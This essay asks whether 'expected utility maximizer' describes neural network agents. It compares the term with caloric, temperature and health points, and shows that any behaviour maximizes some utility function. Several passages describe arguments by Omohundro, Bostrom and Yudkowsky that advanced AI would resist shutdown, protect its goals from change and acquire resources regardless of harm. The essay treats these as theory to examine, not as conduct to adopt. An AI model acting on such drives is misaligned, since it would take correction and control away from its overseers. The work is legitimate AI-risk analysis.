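# Does "expected utility maximizer" describe neural network agents, or is it an empty idealization?

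## What is an expected utility maximizer, and why is the term applied to AI?

An expected utility maximizer is an agent that always takes an option with the highest expected utility, meaning the average utility of the option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The idea comes from economics and decision theory, where it is both a standard of rational choice and a model of how people and firms behave. Since the late 2000s, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have also applied it to advanced AI systems, predicting, for instance, that such systems will resist shutdown, guard their goals against change and gather resources. But today's most capable AI systems are neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing by hand, and nobody puts a utility function into them. It is therefore unclear whether the term describes these systems accurately, roughly or not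 at all.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses. A preference is a comparison between two options, and a utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5 in any weather, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry without one has utility 10. Taking the umbrella therefore has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so an expected utility maximizer takes the umbrella.

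Suppose the three outcomes stay in the same order, but their utilities change to 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for having free hands. Leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, which is more than 4, so the maximizer leaves it at home. A ranking of outcomes is therefore not enough to determine what to do under uncertainty. The choice also depends on the differences between the utilities, and someone has to explain where those differences come from.

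Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, used people's attitudes to risk, as shown by their choices between lotteries, to measure how far apart outcomes are in utility. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 3/4 chance of one holiday and a 1/4 chance of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with the odds varied until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. If she is indifferent when the chance is 1/10, Bangkok is barely better than Amsterdam for her.

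This procedure takes for granted that she values a lottery at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern removed that assumption by starting from four conditions, or axioms, on the preferences themselves:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either favours one or counts them exactly equal.
- Transitivity: an agent that ranks Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, and Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, also ranks Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam.
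- Continuity: if Cardiff beats Bangkok and Bangkok beats Amsterdam, then a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam beats Bangkok when the chance of Cardiff is high enough, and loses to Bangkok when it is low enough. No outcome is so terrible that the agent refuses even the tiniest risk of it.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. An agent that prefers Cardiff to Bangkok also prefers a coin flip between Cardiff and staying at home to a coin flip between Bangkok and staying at home.

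For preferences that obey all four, a utility function $u$ exists that reproduces every one of the agent's comparisons. In the notation of Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, where $L(\omega)$ is the probability that lottery $L$ gives to outcome $\omega$ and $\succeq$ means "the agent likes at least as much as":

$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\geq\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega)$$

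The proof follows the holiday example. Continuity implies that the agent likes each outcome just as much as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble becomes the outcome's utility. Independence implies that replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble doesn't change how much the agent likes the lottery. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam therefore becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam, and 3/8 is the expected utility of the original lottery. Once every lottery has this form, the agent prefers whichever gives the greater chance of the best outcome.

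The utility function is unique up to scale and zero point. Replacing $u$ by $au + b$, with $a$ positive, changes none of the agent's choices. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could equally have utilities 1, 4 and 5, which are the old values multiplied by four with one added. A utility of 5 therefore has no meaning by itself, and comparing one agent's 5 with another's makes no sense without further assumptions. The theorem also places no limit on what the agent prefers, so an agent that prefers rain and wet shoes can satisfy the axioms.

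Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies only to preferences that obey the axioms, and whether any actual creature or machine has such preferences is a separate, empirical question. People often don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility, the theory makes faulty predictions about many real human decisions, though this leaves open whether people *should* choose as it prescribes. The theorem also takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given. Later results, including Leonard Savage's, derive both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences, but they require more axioms.

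### What training puts into a network

A neural network is a long calculation done in layers. Its input is a set of numbers that encode, for example, a text or an image. The first layer multiplies these by other numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed operation and passes the output to the next layer, which does the same. A large network has billions of weights, which together determine how it responds to any input.

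A network that chooses actions implements a policy, which is a rule, possibly with some randomness, for choosing the next action based on what the system has observed and done so far. A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A surrounding program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. If some of the resulting text consists of commands that search the web or execute code, and the results come back as input, the model is working as an agent, though its policy still amounts to probabilities for the next token.

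Training sets a network's weights. Engineers start with random weights and choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs. In the first stage of training a language model, the loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 3 if it was 0.05. The training program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. In later stages, as Levine describes them, developers train the model to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, and more recently to show a particular character and to solve mathematical and coding problems whose answers a program can check. Much of this later work uses reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the network's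 actions and training makes high-scoring actions more probable.

Loss and reward somewhat resemble utility functions, since both score how well things went, but they are part of the training program rather than the network. After training, engineers could delete both, leaving only the weights, without changing anything the network does. In a traditional chess program, by contrast, programmers write explicit code that scores positions and searches for the move leading to the best score it can find. Nothing in the design of a trained network corresponds to that code.

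A language model's loss also differs in kind from a utility function, because it scores predictions against text, while a utility function ranks outcomes in the world. Reward comes closer. Levine treats it as an explicit encoding of an objective, but adds that a trained agent often does not end up with the reward function as its effective utility function. Training might still build something in the weights that functions as a utility function, but researchers would have to discover it, because they cannot infer it from how they made the system.

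### Behaving like a maximizer and computing like one

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) distinguishes two meanings of the claim that a system maximizes expected utility. On the stronger meaning, the system has an explicit utility function and explicit probabilities, calculates the expected utility of each act open to it, and picks the act with the highest. On the weaker meaning, the system is representable as a maximizer, meaning that it chooses as a maximizer of some utility function would, whatever produces the choices. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports only the weaker claim.

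Calling an agent an expected utility maximizer tells us little about how it works inside. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, gives an example in his essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). A hospital administrator named Robert spends a fixed budget to save as many lives as he can, and cares nothing for money in itself. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and no options fall in between. An observer can describe him as pricing a life at $510,000 or, equally well, at $590,000. Robert may have no figure in mind. He may even find the idea of one repugnant, and move money around the budget until he sees no way to save anyone else.

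A system whose behaviour fits expected utility theory may not have one component that holds its beliefs and another that holds its values, so a search for them could find nothing. A commenter on the forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* gives the example of the Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, to show that inference and decision need not be in separate modules.

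The two meanings also go with different ideas of what a preference is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains a choice. Many economists have instead taken it to be the disposition to choose. On the economists' reading, completeness is almost guaranteed, because an agent that must pick an option always will. On the philosophers' reading, an agent may have no view about how two options compare, and then its pick doesn't reveal a preference between them. Bales adopts the economists' reading for AI because he wants to predict what systems do without ascribing mental states to them. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it makes the term easier to satisfy and raises the worry that everything satisfies it.

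Bales also holds that for prediction it doesn't matter which of the two claims is true. This seems right only if there is reason to expect that a utility function that fits a network's past choices will also fit its choices in unfamiliar circumstances. A mechanism inside the network that computed those utilities would be a good reason to expect this. Without one, a researcher would need some other reason. Whether such a mechanism exists also matters for control, because engineers could hope to find, inspect and perhaps alter it.

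### How the term entered AI safety

Economics and AI research both used expected utility long before anyone worried about superhuman machines, so the term was already available. The argument that advanced AI in general would become a maximizer goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. His *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume the following year, describes "drives", which are tendencies a system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. He presented a short version of the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008.

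Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) begins with any system that takes the actions most likely to achieve some goal, explicitly including systems built from neural networks. It then appeals to a version of the expected utility theorem that covers the agent's own probabilities. According to this theorem, an agent that doesn't behave as if it maximizes expected utility can be exploited, losing resources without getting anything it values in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. Omohundro argues that competitors in markets and in nature remove such flaws, but only the ones they are currently exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove all of them, provided that doing so takes few enough resources, and so it ends up as the rational agent of economics.

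He then derives what such a machine would do, using a chess-playing robot as a deliberately harmless example. The robot would resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. It would protect its utility function, because with a different one it would not pursue chess in the future. It would also acquire matter, energy and computing time without regard to whom it harms, because more of these mean more or better chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) restates the last point in general form, arguing that most goals need resources, so maximizing expected utility yields subgoals about resources.

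Omohundro's talk moves from one meaning of the term to the other. The theorem supports the claim that the agent behaves *as if* it maximized expected utility, but Omohundro goes on to say that the utility function must be explicitly represented and that the system will safeguard it. He gives self-modification as the reason, because a system that expects future versions of itself to make further changes had better write down clearly what the changes are for. That additional premise about how the system operates does not come from von Neumann and Morgenstern, and it applies much less to a network that engineers train from outside and that doesn't redesign itself.

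In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with widely different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation, keeping their final goals intact, improving their own thinking, and acquiring better technology and resources. Bostrom credits Omohundro with the underlying idea, but he states both theses in terms of goals, without mentioning utility functions. He is also less convinced that agents face pressure to be consistent, because an agent that does not expect to meet clever bookmakers loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and may save itself effort.

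He does discuss the maximizer in a footnote, using the example of an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. An ordinary goal-seeker might make them and stop. An expected utility maximizer can still raise the probability that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification, so it tests them repeatedly. Each test raises that probability by less than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and acquiring resources to do so, as long as no alternative has a higher expected utility.

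Yudkowsky did the most to argue that expected utility was the right framework. According to Bales, Omohundro first hinted at the argument about AI in a 2008 paper, and Yudkowsky developed it more fully in 2015. In the 2017 essay, Yudkowsky defends the framework by arguing that an agent whose choices fit no consistent set of utilities must be following a strategy that some other available strategy beats. The usual illustration is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent poorer. He concedes that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but replies that if a powerful machine's remaining mistakes are too subtle for humans to notice, it may make sense for humans to think of it as coherent anyway. He claims only the weaker meaning, and says he has not proved that any specific number exists in the agent's head.

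Later writers separate the claims these arguments were meant to support. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* distinguishes the hypothesis that the first AI of human-level generality will behave as if it maximizes a utility function from the hypothesis that AI will do so more and more as it moves well beyond human ability. Someone could accept only the second. Erratic choices by a present-day network would then be weak evidence against it, but a steady failure to become more consistent as networks become more capable would be considerable evidence. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) makes the still weaker claim that there is some pressure toward coherence, of unknown and possibly negligible strength.

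### Three possible verdicts

The term describes a neural network agent in the weaker sense only if a single utility function keeps predicting the network's choices as circumstances change, and the function isn't so flexible that it could have been fitted to any choices. To show that the term applies in the stronger sense, researchers would have to find the expected utility computation inside the network.

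No physical system can fit the classical picture exactly because, as Levine points out, it assumes unlimited computing power, with perfect updating of beliefs and a search through an exponentially large space of possible futures. So a careful defender will usually mean that the maximizer is an idealization, a description known to be false in detail but either close enough to use or open to correction. Physicists, for example, calculate the fall of a stone without air resistance and add drag when they need a better answer. The maximizer would be justified in the same way if people could say what it leaves out, such as the limits on computation, and if adding those things back improved predictions about networks.

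The third verdict is that the term is empty, like "caloric", the fluid that physicists once believed heat to be. They drew some correct results from the idea, but no such fluid exists. If "expected utility maximizer" is empty in the same way, a fitted utility function might still summarize a network's recorded choices, but it would correspond to nothing in the network, and no series of corrections would bring it closer to what the network does. The verdict can also differ between the two meanings of the term, because a network could choose very nearly as a maximizer would without computing a utility internally.

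## What would make the concept empty, as caloric turned out to be?

### The fluid theory of heat

In the late eighteenth century, Joseph Black, Antoine Lavoisier and Pierre-Simon Laplace used caloric to explain why bodies warm and cool, why gases expand when heated, and why boiling water absorbs a great deal of heat without getting hotter. The philosopher Stathis Psillos, in *Resisting the pessimistic induction*, describes caloric as an indestructible fluid of fine particles that raises the temperature of any body that absorbs it. On this theory, caloric flows from hot bodies to cold ones, and its total quantity never changes. Laplace held that the caloric around the molecules of a gas makes them repel one another, which would explain why a gas presses on its container.

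To explain boiling, caloric theorists also had to distinguish free caloric, which affects a thermometer, from latent caloric, which combines with the substance of a body and leaves its temperature unchanged. In their account, boiling water turns free caloric into latent caloric, which the steam releases when it condenses.

Some scientists throughout this period correctly held that heat is the motion of a body's particles. Yet French scientists who believed in caloric, or at least calculated as if they did, reached two results that physicists still use.

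### Laplace and the speed of sound

Isaac Newton calculated the speed of sound as 979 feet per second, using the formula $u = \sqrt{p/\rho}$, where $p$ is the pressure of air and $\rho$ is its density. Observers who timed the delay between the flash and the bang of a distant gun got about 1,142. According to *Laplace and the Speed of Sound* (Finn, 1964), Newton explained the difference by supposing that solid particles take up a tenth of the distance through air and that sound crosses them instantly. This raised his figure to 1,088, and he attributed the rest to water vapour.

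By 1802 Laplace had found the real cause. Newton's formula assumes that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave squeezes it. But the squeezing releases heat, and the wave passes so quickly that the heat has no time to escape. The warmer air pushes back harder than Newton assumed, so the wave travels faster. In 1816 Laplace gave the corrected formula:

$$u = \sqrt{\gamma\,\frac{p}{\rho}}$$

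Here $\gamma$ is the ratio of two specific heats. A specific heat is the heat needed to warm a given amount of a substance by one degree, and for air it is larger if the air can expand as it warms. Laplace's explanation was that some of the caloric raises the temperature of the expanding air while the rest becomes latent, and that compressing the air releases the latent part.

To calculate the speed of sound, Laplace needed a value for $\gamma$, and caloric theory did not give him a reliable one. Delaroche and Bérard had reported that air at a 36 percent higher pressure gives off 24 percent more heat. Laplace divided 0.36 by 0.24, got 1.5, and predicted a speed of 345 metres per second, close to the measured 337. But the heat measurement was wrong. According to Finn, the 24 percent figure should also have been 36 percent, in which case Laplace's method would have given a ratio of 1 and no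 correction to Newton. Laplace adopted a completely different theory of how caloric produces pressure in 1821 and revised it in 1822, and each version fitted the same faulty measurement.

In 1823 Laplace used a direct measurement of the ratio of specific heats, 1.3748, and calculated the speed of sound as 337.7 metres per second, against a new experimental value of 340.9. Finn judges this calculation essentially independent of any theory of heat, and holds that caloric had played no important part in the statements of 1802 and 1816 either. If that is right, the successful part of Laplace's work was the claim that compression heats air faster than the heat can escape. His models of caloric were so easy to adjust that their agreement with the data was no evidence for them.

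### Carnot's limit on engines

Caloric mattered more to the argument the French engineer Sadi Carnot published in 1824. In a steam engine, heat passes from a hot furnace to a cold condenser. Carnot thought the engine worked like a waterwheel, with caloric in place of the water and the temperature difference in place of the height of the fall. He wanted to know whether some substance other than steam could produce more work from the same fall of caloric.

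Heat that flows directly from a hot body to a cold one does no work, so the best engine must avoid such contact. Carnot imagined a gas in a cylinder with a piston, which goes through four steps:

1. The gas touches the furnace and expands. It absorbs caloric and stays at the furnace's temperature.
2. The gas expands further without touching either body, and cools to the condenser's temperature.
3. The gas touches the condenser while the piston compresses it. It gives up caloric and stays at the condenser's temperature.
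4. The piston compresses the gas further, with no contact, until it is back at the furnace's temperature and its original volume.

The gas is hotter while it expands than while the piston compresses it, so it pushes harder on the piston during expansion than during compression, and the cycle yields work. The engine can also run in reverse, using the same amount of work to move the same amount of caloric from the condenser to the furnace.

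Suppose a reversible engine produces 20 units of work when 100 units of caloric fall from the furnace to the condenser, and a better engine produces 25 units from the same fall. The owner can use 20 of the 25 units to drive the reversible engine backward, which lifts all 100 units of caloric back to the furnace. This restores the furnace and condenser to their starting state and leaves 5 units of work over. Repeating the cycle would create unlimited work from nothing. Carnot took this to be impossible, and concluded that no engine working between two temperatures can produce more work from the same fall of caloric than a reversible one, whatever substance it uses.

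One step of the proof relies on the conservation of caloric. It assumes that all 100 units that leave the furnace reach the condenser, so the reversible engine can return them all to the furnace. Carnot wrote in a footnote that denying conservation would overthrow the whole theory of heat, and added that the theory's main principles needed careful examination.

### Clausius recovers the result

In the 1840s James Joule produced heat by friction and other mechanical means, and found the amount was proportional to the work he put in. Heat could not be produced this way if it were a fluid that nobody can create or destroy. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, knew of Joule's experiments but kept Carnot's assumption in 1849 because he thought giving it up would lead to innumerable other difficulties.

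The German physicist Rudolf Clausius, in *On the Moving Force of Heat* (1850), thought the difficulties were smaller. He kept Carnot's principle and dropped only the added claim that no heat is lost. He held that an engine that produces work uses up a proportional amount of heat and passes the rest to the condenser. If heat and work are measured in the same units, the reversible engine takes 100 units of heat from the furnace, turns 20 into work and delivers 80 to the condenser.

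This change breaks Carnot's proof. The better engine now takes 100 units of heat from the furnace, produces 25 units of work and delivers 75 units of heat to the condenser. The reversible engine, running backward on 20 units of work, takes 80 units of heat from the condenser and returns 100 to the furnace. Five units of work are still left over, but they come from the 5 units of heat the condenser has lost rather than from nothing.

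Clausius therefore had the better engine do only as much work as the reversible one consumes. To produce 20 units of work, the better engine takes 80 units of heat from the furnace and delivers 60 to the condenser. The reversible engine, running backward, uses that work to take 80 units from the condenser and deliver 100 to the furnace. No work is left over, and the total heat is unchanged. But 20 units of heat have moved from the cold condenser to the hot furnace, with no other change. Clausius rejected this outcome because heat everywhere tends to even out differences of temperature. Carnot's limit on engines therefore still holds, but it rests on this premise instead of the conservation of caloric.

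Some of Carnot's other conclusions did depend on the conservation of caloric. In a cycle between two temperatures one degree apart, a gas absorbs more heat while it expands than it gives up during compression, because some of the heat turns into work. Carnot believed that all the caloric that went in had to come out again, so he explained the difference by inferring that a gas has a larger specific heat when it fills a larger volume. He found support for this in Delaroche and Bérard's measurements, which had also misled Laplace. But Clausius showed that if the particles of a gas do not attract one another, its specific heat at constant volume can depend only on temperature.

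Clausius also showed that the question of how much heat a body contains has no answer, though it would have one if heat were a fluid, as the caloric theory held. The heat needed to bring a gas from one state to another depends on the route, because the gas does different amounts of work along the way. For example, heating the gas and then letting it expand takes a different amount of heat from letting it expand first and then heating it. Steam also doesn't contain the latent heat that went into boiling the water. That heat has become work, partly in pulling the particles apart and partly in pushing back the surrounding air, and condensation produces new heat.

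### What philosophers conclude from caloric

Scientific realists often argue that a theory's success would be a miracle unless the theory were at least approximately true. The philosopher Larry Laudan replied with a list of theories, including the caloric theory of heat, that succeeded for a time even though the things they described do not exist. He argued that success is not evidence that a theory is true, whether the theory is past or present. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

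Psillos concedes that a successful theory is rarely true as a whole, but he credits its success only to the parts that produced it. On his definition, a hypothesis contributes indispensably to a prediction if the rest of the theory yields the prediction only when the hypothesis is added, and no other available hypothesis could take its place. He does not count a substitute that somebody invents by writing the wanted prediction into it. Psillos argues that the parts of caloric theory that meet this definition survived, whereas the material fluid was not needed for the theory's successes. *A Philosophical Study Of The Transition From The Caloric Theory Of Heat* (1994) applies this argument to the laws of calorimetry, the heating of gases by rapid compression and Carnot's theory of engines.

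The reply may seem to rely on hindsight, since anyone can identify the important parts of a theory after seeing which ones survived. Psillos answers that scientists at the time drew the distinction themselves. Some evidence supports this, since Laplace and Lavoisier remarked that the meaning of "specific heat" did not depend on one's view of what heat is. Carnot fits less well, because he had doubts about the assumption his proof required.

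Hasok Chang (2002), in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, rejects Psillos's reading. He argues that beliefs about the properties of material caloric were central to the theory's successes, so the case still favours Laudan. He adds that even when part of a theory survives, its survival doesn't show that it is true. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, argues that ordinary standards of historical accuracy can settle the dispute, by comparing the rival accounts of what Black and Lavoisier claimed about heat as a material substance.

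Carnot's proof partly supports both Chang and Psillos. It requires heat to be conserved, but not to be a fluid. In 1824, though, the main reason to think heat was conserved was that people took it for a kind of matter, and Clausius didn't supply the premise that replaced conservation until 26 years later. Chang therefore seems closer to the truth about how Carnot reached his result, and Psillos about what the result requires. What a result requires matters more for predictions about AI, because a prediction that a writer reached by imagining a perfect maximizer may still follow from a weaker premise that is true. Someone has to find that premise, as Clausius did for Carnot's result.

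Whether a word survives is a poor guide to whether the concept was empty. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, points out that scientists can keep a term through a radical change of theory, or drop one even though much of the theory remains. AI researchers might likewise keep saying "utility function" while meaning something quite different, or abandon the term and keep most of the predictions.

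### Temperature and the ideal gas

Temperature began as a much vaguer idea than caloric, the sensation of hot and cold. Early instruments showed only that one thing was warmer than another. Makers then added a scale by marking two fixed points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. But mercury and alcohol thermometers that agree at both points disagree in between. Gases offered a better standard, since they all expand by nearly the same fraction for the same rise in temperature. According to lecture notes from NYU, Laplace's 1821 theoretical argument for the air thermometer started from the amount of free caloric in each molecule. The gas scale outlasted that argument, and Thomson later used Carnot's result to define a temperature scale that depends on no particular substance.

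At each stage people could use existing thermometers to build better ones, then use those to find the errors in the old ones. The numbers on the scale changed, but most judgements about which of two bodies was hotter did not. A concept can therefore start out crude and depend on a false theory for part of its history without being empty, as long as different ways of measuring it increasingly agree.

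The ideal gas is an idealization. Clausius used its law in the form $pv = R(a + t)$, where $p$ is pressure, $v$ is volume, $t$ is temperature in degrees Celsius, $R$ is a constant for each gas and $a$ is about 273. If air obeyed the law exactly, each degree of heating would raise its pressure at constant volume by the same fraction as it would raise its volume at constant pressure. The measured fractions were 0.003665 for pressure and 0.003670 for volume. Clausius knew that the measured values increase with pressure, and that gases deviate most from the law when they are close to condensing. He treated the law as a limit that real gases approach.

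Physicists later learned to correct it term by term. In the modern notation, where $V$ is the volume of one mole of gas (a fixed number of molecules), $R$ is now the same constant for every gas and $T$ is temperature measured from absolute zero, the corrected law is

$$\frac{pV}{RT} = 1 + \frac{B(T)}{V} + \frac{C(T)}{V^2} + \dots$$

If we keep only the 1 on the right, this is the ideal gas law. The term with $B$ corrects for forces between pairs of molecules, the term with $C$ for forces among groups of three, and so on. In a thin gas, $V$ is large and the corrections are tiny. We can therefore use the series to tell when the idealization is accurate and how to improve it.

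The difference from caloric is not quite as sharp as this suggests. Clausius noted that when an engine's furnace and condenser are at nearly the same temperature, the heat it uses up is negligible compared with the heat that passes through it. Conservation of caloric is then a good approximation, which helps explain why the theory worked so well for so long. But friction produces heat for as long as the rubbing continues, and no small correction to a theory of a fixed stock of fluid can account for that.

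### Utilities and health points

In an online discussion of a post on coherence arguments by Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, one participant compared utilities to health points, which video games use to track how much injury a character can take before dying. Another replied by imagining a theorem showing that doctors' best strategy for deciding which patients to treat first involves health points. Each patient would have a number of points and would very probably die at zero, and a bullet in the thigh would take about five points from anyone. The second participant argued that such a theorem would be a great advance in understanding health, even if it left "damage" unexplained.

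The first participant agreed that health points would be valuable if they helped doctors set priorities, and compared this to how economists use utilities. But an engineer trying to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about cells, tissues or metabolic pathways, because health points are not well defined at that level. On this view, people who reason about the design of advanced AI in terms of utilities make the same mistake by skipping the concepts, instincts and desires that make up a goal, and the role each plays in thought.

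A third participant instead blamed the practice of treating every utility function as equally meaningful, even one that merely encodes a single exact course of events and doesn't look like a goal. This participant suggested that maximizing a utility function might capture most of what matters about having goals if the allowed functions were suitably restricted, based partly on how the agent thinks. The first participant doubted this and drew an analogy, admittedly a loose one, to the researchers who built early AI systems out of explicit symbols. They had also tried to map a mind's concepts onto mathematical formalisms, and had failed badly.

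Nobody thinks health points are a hidden substance, as people once thought caloric was. The points summarize a patient's condition, and a summary can be accurate even if nothing inside the patient corresponds to it. Utilities could likewise summarize a network accurately without corresponding to anything inside it, but they would then not help an engineer find the network's goals in its weights and change them.

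### Four questions about utility

Caloric, temperature and the ideal gas suggest four questions to ask of "expected utility maximizer":

- Does the term rule anything out? Laplace could adjust caloric to fit a faulty measurement. If every possible behaviour maximizes some utility function, then calling a network a maximizer predicts nothing until somebody restricts which functions count.
- Does it pick out something in the system? Even if no mechanism in a network computes utilities, different methods of measuring its utilities should give similar answers, as good thermometers do.
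- Do the conclusions drawn with it depend on it? Carnot's limit on engines survived the loss of caloric, and his claim about specific heats did not. Predictions that AI systems will seek power need sorting in the same way, by finding out which of them follow from weaker premises.
- Can it be corrected by degrees? If so, each correction for what the maximizer leaves out should improve predictions about networks, as the terms with $B$ and $C$ improve the gas law. A measure of how goal-directed a system is, in place of a yes-or-no label, might be one way to start.

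## Does every behaviour maximize some utility function?

Every behaviour maximizes some utility function, provided the function can rank complete histories, meaning full sequences of a system's observations and actions rather than just final outcomes. If the function is restricted to ranking less than that, some behaviour doesn't maximize any such function. Economists know exactly which consumer purchases one restricted version excludes.

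### A utility function for any device

Suppose a device moves left or right three times and then stops. It has eight possible histories, from LLL to RRR. If it produces LRL, we can assign that history a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0. The device can then get a utility of 1 only by moving left, then right, then left, so it takes the option with the highest utility at every step.

If the device had produced RRL, we could have assigned the 1 to RRL instead. For each of the eight histories, some utility function ranks it highest, so an observer who knows only that the device maximizes some utility function can't predict what it will do. If she also believes that its utility rises with the number of left moves, she can predict LLL, and a single right move would prove her wrong.

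The same construction works under uncertainty. Suppose a lamp shows red or green before each move. A history now consists of three colours and three moves, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 possible histories. The device's policy determines its moves for each of the eight possible colour sequences, so only eight histories can occur under that policy. If those eight have utility 1 and the other 56 have utility 0, the policy has an expected utility of 1 whatever the probabilities of the colours, and no policy can do better. A policy must choose a move in 14 situations (two after the first colour, four after the second, eight after the third), so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible policies, and each maximizes expected utility for a function built this way. AI Impacts makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates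 that history above every other.

Random behaviour also maximizes some utility function, but this means little. If the device flips a fair coin for each move, all eight histories can occur. A maximizer would leave a choice to a coin only if it valued the results equally, so the function must assign all eight histories the same number. Similarly, if a language model answers "yes" to a question nine times in ten and "no" the rest of the time, the function must assign both answers the same number, so it doesn't reflect that "yes" is nine times as common.

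### Shah's twitching robot

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah drew a conclusion about AI risk from this construction in 2018, though other writers had noticed it earlier. One of his examples is a robot that only twitches, for instance because its motors run on random numbers. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives a version in which a creature twitching on the ground may have a utility function that returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does in each situation, and Shah's robot perfectly maximizes a function of this kind.

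Yet the robot isn't trying to twitch. The observer writes the utility function after seeing what happened, so if the robot's power fails and it lies still, the function assigns utility 1 to the history in which it lies still. A robot that maximized the number of its twitches would have a reason to guard its power supply and stock up on spare motors.

As Fernandez summarizes the argument, any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, meaning aimed at bringing about some outcome across varied circumstances. So the fact that a system's behaviour maximizes some utility function doesn't show that the system is goal-directed. Goal-directed agents have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources. Shah therefore concluded that no coherence theorem shows, by itself, that advanced AI will do these things.

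He did not conclude that AI will be harmless. He thought people would probably build goal-directed systems, but because of what people want and how they build things, which has to be argued separately. He also expected a system that calculates with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since a function that is written out has to be fairly simple.

Shah applied the same point to the warning that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe. A function might assign 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and its only error might be assigning 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe. That error would not lead to anything terrible. The warning applies to functions that are wrong about something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, but these are a small, special subset of all possible utility functions.

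### The trader who goes in a circle

A trader owns item A and ten units of money. She pays one unit to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. She now has A and seven units. Suppose her utility depends only on what she holds at the end, and rises with money. Then A with ten units is worth more to her than A with seven, and she could have kept it by refusing every trade. No function of this kind describes her, however she values A, B and C. (This is a money pump, but here it only serves to test a description.)

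If utility can depend on the whole history, the agent who makes the three trades maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to the history with those trades and 0 to every other, including the one in which she keeps her money. Utility that depends on history is sometimes the right description, even if this function looks contrived. A tourist who pays three bus fares to go round a city and back to her hotel ends up where she started with less money, but nobody thinks she is confused, because she wanted the ride. People also care whether they reached a summit on foot or by cable car.

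Even a rule about final holdings depends on a judgement about which differences count. After her trades, the trader remembers making them. If that memory counts as something she holds, then A with seven units and the memory is not simply a poorer version of A with ten. An observer can call her inconsistent only by assuming that the memory doesn't matter to her. That assumption is usually fair, but it is about this particular trader and doesn't follow from any theorem.

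Neural networks make part of this easier. Engineers can restart a trained network with the same weights and the same starting input as often as they like, so it need not remember its earlier choices. They can offer it A or B in one run, B or C in another, and C or A in a third. But the offers still differ between runs. If utility may depend on the offer as well as the result, a network that picks A over B, B over C and C over A still maximizes some utility function.

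A single restriction on utility functions that suits every possible agent is hard to find. A participant in the discussion of *What are we assuming about utility functions?* tried three. Requiring the function to be simple fails because human values are complex. Requiring it to concern only states of the world fails because people care about entire histories, and would prevent suffering in the past if they could. Requiring that humans be able to understand it fails because an AI that extrapolated an octopus's values might arrive at something very alien. These are good objections to a universal rule, but a researcher can still state a restriction for one system and check whether it holds.

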